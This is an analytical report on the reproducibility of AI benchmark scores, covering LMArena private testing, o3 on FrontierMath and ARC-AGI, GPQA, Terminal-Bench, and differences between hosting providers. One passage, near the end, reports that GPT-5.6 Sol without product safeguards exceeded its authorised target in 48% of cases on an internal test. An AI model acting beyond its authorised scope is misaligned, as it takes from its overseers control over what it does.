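| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The model learned from the Arena data to give answers that suited Arena questions, without gaining general knowledge. The experiment does not show that OpenAI or Google trained on their Arena data in this way.

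### The Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings. Its strongest point is about the simulation behind a claim in an early version of the paper that private testing could add 100 points. LMArena objected that this number depended entirely on how different the researchers had assumed the variants to be. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena's technical note, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between models, and that a benchmark is supposed to identify the best model. Both objections are correct. The Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, estimated that luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The best-of-n formula gives 14, so the two sides hardly disagree about luck. The paper now gives 50 points for 20 variants, though one of its summaries still mentions 100 points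 for ten variants.

The bias shrinks gradually as new votes arrive, although LMArena also says that it "quickly goes to zero." If a model won its place with 3,000 private votes and then receives 3,000 new ones, the combined rating still contains half of the original bias. By then the laboratory has announced the model's launch-day rank.

LMArena replies, correctly, that the 17-point gap between the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B is ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this does not refute the paper, which used the experiment to show that a company could benefit from this kind of noise.

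The dispute over open models' share of the Arena is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena says the share is 40.9%, and that the 8.8% figure is too low because it leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. The current paper has separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models, which add up to 38.6%.

LMArena is right that the 112% gain does not apply to the Arena itself. The gain was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, and the same training might have produced a smaller gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings match the Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation comes from ordinary models and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data.

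LMArena's defence against the charge of favouritism is only partly convincing. It says that any provider could submit as many variants as it had the capacity to test, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. It also says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promises to "explicitly state" in future that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier policy did not make this clear. A small laboratory could have read the policy without learning that it could test 27 variants. LMArena also confirms that it shows the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience.

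According to the reply, the Arena had also always published results only for publicly available models. That is hard to reconcile with the Arena ranking an experimental version of Maverick second when the public could download only the other version.

### Rules and business by late 2026

The researchers' two main demands were that the Arena publish the score of every variant it tests and limit each provider to a small number of private variants at a time, such as three. The Arena has adopted neither. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets providers test multiple variants as far as capacity allows. The Arena sends the results to the provider privately and then removes the model, and a provider can withdraw a model before testing ends. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model.

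The Arena now labels a score from private testing as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. In its 2025 reply, it had promised this label only when a provider tested more than ten models in parallel. The label matters because a private test can end after as few as 1,000 votes, and with that few, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average.

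A provider that wants a score shortly before its model is public must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, the Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the right one. This rule addresses the Maverick problem. The April policy also included a sentence letting a provider choose a system prompt for a public model's test. That sentence is missing from the later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

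The Arena has become more open about retired models, which it has recorded in a public list since June 2025. It is less clear whether it has become more open about votes. In its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but its 2026 policies mention only "a fraction of the data".

The university project has become a company that sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. It began selling them in September 2025, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). Its annualised revenue was $30 million in January 2026 and had reached $100 million by June (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double its January valuation (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million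 Series B*, 2026). When it announced the funding, the Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on that role. Nothing in these reports suggests that paying customers get better ratings, but the Arena now has a financial reason to keep private testing attractive to them.

Outsiders still can't check how much private selection affects the leaderboard. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) tried to calculate how many hidden variants it would take to undermine a claimed lead. Variants tested on a fixed benchmark share some of their good or bad luck because they answer the same questions, but on the Arena each variant gets its own voters and questions. The study's analysis of 135,632 public battles was consistent with each variant's luck being independent, the case in which each extra attempt inflates the best score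 most. But it had no complete record of the private candidates, so it could not establish whether its correction applied to any actual ranking.

Rankings based on Arena data have weaknesses besides private testing. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that strategic voting, strategic prompts and the strategic choice of which models to enter could all change the rankings.

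## Repeating a laboratory's score: o3 on FrontierMath, GPQA and Terminal-Bench

Like Llama 4, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored lower than its published result when outsiders tested the released version in April 2025. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that o3 solved about 25% of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, measured about 10%.

### Why o3's score fell

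More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original FrontierMath problems, which Epoch AI kept unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. When the benchmark launched in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. o3 later scored 25.2%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's copy of a TechCrunch article. Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering, for example by thinking for longer or making many attempts.

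The 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. If OpenAI used 180 problems, as Epoch AI believes, its score had a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with about 1.8 for Epoch AI's score on 290 problems. The gap is four times the standard error of the difference. There are four other possible causes.

| Possible cause | What is confirmed | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | OpenAI says the released o3 was a different model | not measured |
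| Compute | OpenAI says customers did not get the earlier level of compute | probably most of the gap |
| Harness | nothing; Epoch AI suspects OpenAI's was more powerful | unknown |
| Problem set | Epoch AI's set dates from after OpenAI's announcement | could explain part of the gap |

ARC Prize had tested an early version of o3, called o3-preview, and OpenAI confirmed to the organization that the released model was different. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) adds that OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made it cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology.

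The best evidence that compute was the main cause is that OpenAI's own December results included a lower-bound score matching Epoch AI's figure, as BusinessGhana points out. OpenAI had therefore seen a score near 10% before it changed the model and before Epoch AI changed the problem set. This isn't proof, because the effects of those later changes could have cancelled each other out.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a different set of problems, a stronger harness or more compute. The 290 problems in Epoch AI's test come from a set dated February 2025, so OpenAI cannot have used that set in December 2024. If the newer set contained all 180 older problems, a model that solved 45 of those (25%) and none of the 110 new ones would score 15.5% on the full set, so the new problems could account for at most about 10 of the 15 missing points.

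Epoch AI's test conditions may also have lowered o3's score. Its harness lets a model run Python code before submitting an answer, but stops the model when it uses up its token budget. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised that budget tenfold, to 1 million tokens, because models were increasingly running out. The April test therefore probably gave o3 about 100,000 tokens per problem. According to Candid.Technology, OpenAI's cheaper o3-mini (at high effort) and o4-mini both scored higher than o3 on FrontierMath, so the released o3 may have been capable of more than 10%.

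### o3 before and after release on ARC-AGI-1

ARC Prize tested o3 both before and after its release on ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark of static puzzles. Both tests used the same semi-private set of 100 tasks, so a change of problems cannot explain the difference in scores.

| Model | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
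| Released o3 | high effort | 60.8% |
| Released o3 | medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3 | low effort | 41% |

Even the preview's lower-compute run beat the released model's best score by 15 points. BusinessGhana quotes ARC Prize saying that every version of o3 on sale used less compute than the version ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. OpenAI did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI. To separate the effects of compute and training, outsiders would need to run the preview with less compute or the released model with more, which they cannot do.

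In April 2025 the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks at high effort before failing or timing out, and 82% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because earlier answers were more often right and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that o3 also failed at lower effort. ARC Prize later published a complete high-effort score of 60.8%, which was 21 points lower. At medium effort the model returned 93 answers and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so the medium-effort score could have been as high as 60%.

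ARC Prize also had to estimate what the preview cost, because OpenAI never sold it. Its latest estimate, based on the price of a related model, is $26 per task with six samples and $4,560 per task with 1,024. An earlier estimate for the six-sample run was $200 per task, or $20,000 for all 100 tasks. The 75.7% score qualified for the public leaderboard because ARC Prize put the run's cost below $10,000. It would not have qualified at $20,000. The released model cost $0.50 per task at high effort.

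### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but the public learned this only on 20 December 2024, the day the company announced o3's score. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems, owns them, and has the solutions to most of them. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known who was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

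Epoch AI is allowed to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it cannot share the questions and answers without OpenAI's written consent. This makes it hard for a third group to check Epoch AI's scores.

A company that has the solutions could train a model on them or choose between checkpoints by their scores on the same problems. No published evidence shows that OpenAI did either. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI then prepared 50 such problems. But its April test used the released model, so the test could not show whether the December score was right.

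Later results give a rough test of whether access helps. FrontierMath's original problems make up Tiers 1 to 3, and Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* compare the scores of OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions the company has with their scores on the held-out ones.

| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
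|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did worse on the problems OpenAI can see than on the held-out ones. If they had learned the solutions, they should have done better. Epoch AI says neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. The comparison also depends on the two groups being equally hard. If the held-out Tier 4 problems are easier, that could hide some benefit from access. A better check would be to run another company's model on both groups and see whether OpenAI's models have an unusually large advantage on the problems OpenAI can see.

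### FrontierMath scores in 2026

Neither of o3's scores can be compared with recent ones, because Epoch AI has since repaired FrontierMath. OpenAI noticed during testing that the benchmark contained more errors than expected, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 新浪网. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one.

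On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, in which it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, though the order of the models stayed similar. The old version had therefore understated what models could do, because a correct solution to a faulty problem could count as wrong.

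On the new version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 in June. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, missing one of the 41 private problems. Fourteen months earlier, when Epoch AI introduced the tier, the best score was about 5%.

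Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 saturated. GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem, so every problem now has at least one AI solution. The full set of solutions comes from many models' attempts over more than a year, so it is a much looser measure than any one model's score. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem Astra solved, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

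Epoch AI's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Every model works in the same published harness and can spend up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Because the harness and budget are public, another group could repeat this test more closely than anyone could repeat o3's 25%.

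### Agreement on GPQA Diamond

Self-reported scores have matched independent results much more closely on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI compared its results with published scores for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
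|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

To decide whether a published score was suspicious, Epoch AI subtracted its own score from the published one and divided the difference by the standard error. For GPT-5 this gives (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2, or 0.55. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 59% of the time. Epoch AI counted a difference as significant if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96. The results furthest from zero were 1 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1 for Mistral Large. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory could have inflated its score by taking a majority vote, but found no evidence of this.

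The test rules out large exaggerations but could easily miss small ones. Epoch AI's method would have flagged GPT-5's score only if OpenAI had overstated it by at least 4.3 points. The method is also too lenient, because its standard error includes random variation in which questions the benchmark contains, although both testers used the same 198 questions.

Six of the seven scores in the table that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and across all seven the developers' scores average 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of seven would be higher about one time in 16. This is weak evidence of a small bias, which could come from developers choosing favourable settings or from their running their own models with fewer technical faults. The average difference is much smaller than o3's 15-point difference on FrontierMath.

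### Why agent tests are harder to repeat

Epoch AI explains that a tester repeating a question-and-answer test such as GPQA Diamond mainly has to choose a prompt and a few settings such as temperature. In an agent test, where a model works through many steps with tools, the tester also has to reproduce the harness, the computers on which the model's programs run and sometimes a second AI model. In τ-bench, for example, a second model plays the customer, and changing that model can noticeably change the score.

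Technical faults also lower scores more on long tasks. If one in 1,000 requests to the model's server fails and ruins the attempt, a question that takes one request is lost 0.1% of the time, while a task that takes 100 requests is lost 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Most harnesses retry failed requests, so the real loss is usually smaller, but testers with different retry rules can get different scores from the same model.

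The interface a tester uses to reach the model can also change the score. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on τ-bench with the company's own interface than with the standard one most companies support. An outsider who used the standard interface could have concluded that MiniMax had exaggerated its score.

Agent scores also vary between runs under the same test conditions. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. If an outside tester runs an agent test once and gets a score 3 points away from the laboratory's, that gap is therefore very little evidence of a real difference.

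Two runs can also get the same score by solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two tests of GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app with internet search and one in Epoch AI's usual harness. The model solved six of 48 problems in each test, but only four were the same, so it solved eight different problems in all.

### Memory and processor limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Anthropic found the 6-point effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0 because the scores it got on its own servers did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of server errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

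Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processor time. The benchmark recommends an amount for each task. Anthropic had treated this amount as both the guaranteed share and the maximum, so its system killed any container that went over it, even for a moment. The official leaderboard used a different hosting service, which let containers exceed the amount briefly.

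In an experiment published in February 2026, Anthropic then compared six levels, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount to no limit at all.

| Resource limit | Tasks lost to server errors | Change in score from the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | none |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | just under 2 points, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points |

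The score barely changed at up to three times the recommended amount, because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway. The larger gain beyond that level came from methods that need a lot of memory, which not every model uses. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a strict limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's basic tools and need far less memory. A strict limit therefore favours models that use little memory over those that rely on heavy software, and a generous limit does the reverse, so the limit could change their ranking.

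The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each, and providing five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points until testers have documented and matched their set-ups. This is a sensible minimum, but it accounts only for unknown differences in hardware, and a larger gap may still be statistical noise. On a test with 89 tasks, as in the Terminal-Bench runs by Sun and colleagues, a single score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so gaps well above 3 points between two such runs are also doubtful.

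Anthropic also recommends that benchmarks specify two resource levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Gian Segato, who wrote up Anthropic's experiment, ran this calibration for them. The maintainers also gave every task eight hours, so leading models now rarely run out of time.

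### The same model at different hosting companies

A company that hosts an open-weight model can change the model's score without changing the harness or the questions. Artificial Analysis showed this in August 2025 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which many companies host. It ran the model 32 times at each host on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) gives the median scores from the first test and from an update on 20 August.

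| Host | First test | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, Together.ai and four others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models, which probably explains its very low score. Azure's score was low because it was running an old version of vLLM (a program for serving models) that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. Microsoft fixed this within days, and the score rose by 13.3 points. Before the fix, a tester who requested high effort on Azure would have unknowingly published a medium-effort score.

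Epoch AI found an even wider range on GPQA Diamond with the Chinese model GLM-4.6. Scores ran from about 80% at the best hosts to below 40% at the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts rejected requests because of usage limits, or returned empty or incomplete answers. To measure the hosts' reliability, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. In its ordinary tests it normally repeats failed requests until they work, so its published scores should vary less. It also found that hosts handled newer models worse than established ones. Independent testers are therefore most likely to meet such faults just after a launch, when readers most want their results.

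Using the developer's own service avoids many of these problems, but it means sending the developer the questions. Epoch AI did not want to send FrontierMath questions to DeepSeek, so it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, after checking on public benchmarks that the model performed equally well on both services. Fireworks then produced so many errors that Epoch AI tested only 100 random problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and retried them until they finished, which gave a less precise score.

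The developer's service can fail too. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally counted those as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem, but without these failures its score could in theory have been up to 17 points higher. With GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's API timed out so often that Epoch AI staff entered the problems into the ChatGPT website by hand.

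### What outsiders cannot obtain

Some obstacles make it impossible to repeat a laboratory's score exactly, while others only make it expensive.

| What is missing | Example | Effect on an independent re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Private harness | OpenAI's set-up for o3 on FrontierMath | prevents an exact repeat |
| Hidden reasoning | what GPT-6 Astra carries from one move to the next on ARC-AGI-3 | does not prevent a repeat if the developer's interface preserves it |
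| Withdrawn checkpoint | o3-preview | prevents it |
| Unsold effort level | the level behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench | prevents an exact repeat |
| Internal test | OpenAI's test of whether a model exceeds its authority | prevents it |
| Money for repeated runs | o3-preview with 1,024 samples per task | makes it costly |

An outsider can build a substitute for a private harness, as Epoch AI did for SWE-bench Verified, but this takes skilled work. If the substitute then produces a different score, nobody can tell whether the laboratory exaggerated or the substitute was worse. If the laboratory published its harness, outsiders would only have to pay to run it.

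Outside testers can sometimes measure a model's score without seeing its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize could measure GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% this way because OpenAI's interface preserved the reasoning. If OpenAI withdrew that feature, nobody outside the company could repeat the score.

Outsiders can test a checkpoint that a laboratory never releases only while the laboratory gives them access. ARC Prize has scores for o3-preview because OpenAI invited it to run the test in December 2024. Epoch AI did not take part in OpenAI's FrontierMath run that month.

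A similar problem arises when a laboratory tested its model at an effort level it doesn't sell, although a tester can sometimes get part of the same benefit by paying for many attempts at a lower level and combining the answers. This costs more, and because it doesn't reproduce the original condition, a lower score would be only weak evidence against the published one, though a matching score would give it some support.

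Scores on internal tests are even harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the finished product, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a new internal test, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Other researchers could write a test on the same theme, but they could not check either number without the original tasks and marking.

The cost of repeated runs varies widely. Artificial Analysis spent $3,013 running GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the nine benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, according to its *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. One model's attempt at FrontierMath Erdős can cost up to $20,400. ARC Prize's twelve ARC-AGI-3 runs cost about $358,500 at list prices, and its 1,024-sample run of o3-preview on 100 puzzles cost an estimated $456,000. Halving the noise from run-to-run variation takes four times as many runs. Even for GPQA Diamond,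 which is cheap by these standards, Epoch AI saved money by averaging only four runs per host, instead of the usual eight to 32, when it compared hosting companies.

Independent testers therefore often accept help from the companies they test. OpenAI, Anthropic and two other AI developers gave grants towards Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 and provided free computing credits. Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control, and it published an unfavourable score of 2% for Grok 4 on Tier 4.

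## What reviews say about commercial and competitive incentives

Several academic reviews blame commercial and competitive pressure for problems in AI benchmarking. They show that laboratories have reasons and opportunities to make their scores look good. They offer much less evidence that these reasons, rather than haste or ordinary tuning, explain the choices laboratories make.

### The 2025 interdisciplinary review

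*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, presented the review at the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society.

The researchers found papers by snowball sampling rather than by searching databases by keyword. They started from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* by Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), which argues that no finite set of tasks can measure general ability. They read the works it cited and the works that cited it, then did the same for each relevant paper they found. This helped them find preprints and papers from many disciplines. But they kept only publications that were mainly about the limitations of benchmarks, so a paper reporting that a benchmark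 had worked well was unlikely to be included. The review is therefore a good guide to the criticisms people have made, but not to how common each problem is.

Eriksson and colleagues sort the criticisms into nine overlapping problems: poor data collection and documentation; tests that do not measure what they are meant to; neglect of social context; a narrow range of tasks; the commercial and competitive origins of benchmarks; gaming of benchmarks; benchmarks that become standard through citation rather than quality; tests that go out of date; and risks nobody has thought to test for.

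Eriksson and colleagues' main claim about incentives is that benchmark practices are "fundamentally shaped by cultural, commercial and competitive dynamics", which often put record scores ahead of broader social concerns. The claim concerns the field's priorities, such as which abilities people measure, and they do not say that companies usually choose test conditions to flatter their own models. They come closer to saying so when they discuss gaming, but there they say only that missing documentation makes it possible to adjust and cherry-pick results.

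Some of the evidence the reviews cite is quantitative. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Reuel and colleagues (2024) examined 24 language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for repeating the results. Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked at 30 models and found reports on the overlap between training and test data for only nine.

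The review relies mostly on argument to show the effect of commercial pressure itself. Orr and Kang call benchmarks a "technological spectacle" that companies use for marketing. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam see an "incentive mismatch" between evaluating models carefully and publishing new ones. Both descriptions are plausible, but the review cites no estimate of how many points such pressure adds to a score.

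### Weak statistics in research papers

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, chose their sources more systematically. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 experts selected the final 445. Each of these introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

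The review covers research papers, not launch tables, and many of the researchers had no model to sell. If most of these researchers also left out error bars, then a launch table without them is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because the laboratory may be following the field's usual practice. But researchers compete for publication, and Eriksson and colleagues cite a complaint that publication in AI depends on little besides numbers. Competition could therefore encourage weak reporting even among researchers with nothing to sell.

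### Hardt's case for and against benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay that introduces his book of the same name. He accepts most of the criticism, agreeing that benchmarks encourage gaming and narrow research, rely on poorly paid workers and give large technology companies an advantage, but he explains why he thinks they have worked anyway.

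His case for benchmarks rests on how they rank models. In the 2010s, researchers competed on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Others later built ImageNot, a data set of the same size that was otherwise as different as possible, and trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch. The models' scores changed, but their order stayed the same. A benchmark can therefore identify the better method even if its scores are a poor guide to performance on other data.

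Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every model learned from the same data. Companies now train models on huge collections of web text, and one model may have seen more material like the test than another. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who prepared better for an exam. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Combining many tests into one ranking causes another problem, because adding weak models can change the order of the best ones.

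Unequal test conditions further weaken Hardt's case for benchmarks. If each company chooses its own harness and number of attempts, the ranking of models may be no more reliable than their percentage scores. Hardt still thinks the problems can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

### Reviews and reports from 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, attributes gaps in the evidence about AI agents to the technical difficulty of reliably evaluating their abilities and failures. It adds that there are few systematic tests of agents' reliability and that these tests lack common standards. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the international report also finds that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency.

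*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further and attributes failures in companies' safety testing to incentives and organisation "rather than individual incompetence". The paper supports this claim mainly by argument, and the claim concerns safety tests rather than benchmark scores.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that benchmarking can harm smaller laboratories and some groups of users through "individually defensible practices", without anyone doing anything clearly wrong. It also concedes that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

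### How an incentive could change a score

Together, the reviews suggest that AI laboratories have an incentive to choose test conditions that raise their scores, because good scores bring customers, investment and press coverage. The laboratories control these conditions and can choose flattering ones with little risk, since outsiders rarely check.

**Scores bring money and attention.** Hardt says that technology executives recite their companies' MMLU scores to shareholders. Quanta Magazine describes two earlier benchmark results that affected funding. In 1987, the best AI did no better than simpler statistical methods on a US military research agency's speech test, which contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network's clear win on ImageNet helped to reverse the decline. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that benchmarks have since become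 tools for publicity and for choosing which models to use.

Companies also spend heavily to get good results. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for one high ARC-AGI score. But none of this evidence shows how many customers or investors a company gains from two more points on a coding test. Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta had been trying to rely more on what its own product's users value, because public benchmarks often test things that ordinary people don't do. Zuckerberg said this a few weeks after the dispute over Llama 4's Arena rank, so he had a reason to play down benchmarks.

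The best-supported part of the mechanism is the publisher's control over the test conditions. Laboratories choose their own effort settings, harnesses and prompts, as well as which tests to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reviews the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025.

| What they counted | Result |
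|---|---|
| Benchmarks mentioned | 231 |
| Mentioned by only one developer | 63.2% |
| Mentioned for only one model | 38.5% |
| Created at least partly by a developer that used it on its own model | 36 |

Baack and colleagues also found that companies described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others used it as evidence of reasoning or of skill as an agent. They conclude that benchmarks in these announcements work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements.

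Their figures show selection but not its motive. The sample included models that produce images, audio and video, which need different tests from a chatbot. Most of the benchmarks were also less than three years old, so some had had little time to be widely adopted. A company may also have a good reason to create its own benchmark. *VERA-MH* (2026), which introduces a mental health benchmark, notes that a new model may have abilities that older tests cannot measure. It also warns that a company can release a model and a test together to make the model look better than its rivals, especially if the company could optimise the model for the test during training.

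**Favourable choices are easy to make, and outsiders rarely check them.** Once a laboratory has tested several settings, it can publish the best result with no extra work. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that a widely watched public benchmark encourages people to keep adjusting prompts and settings. However, some favourable choices, such as running a model hundreds of times on each question, take a lot of computation.

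Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer an economic explanation for why companies invest too little in good benchmarks. They write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (from tuning a model to the test, for example), ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. Better questions and audits raise B, but they cost money. The company that pays for them receives only a share α of their value, because everyone else can use the results too. It therefore stops spending before society would want it to.

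For example, suppose the value of a benchmark grows with the square root of the money spent on it. A company that receives a share α of that value will spend α² times the ideal amount, so a company that receives 30% of the value will spend 9% of the ideal. The shortfall follows from the assumption that α is less than 1, and the model gives no estimate of α. The same reasoning applies to anyone considering re-running a laboratory's test, since buyers and rival companies would benefit without paying.

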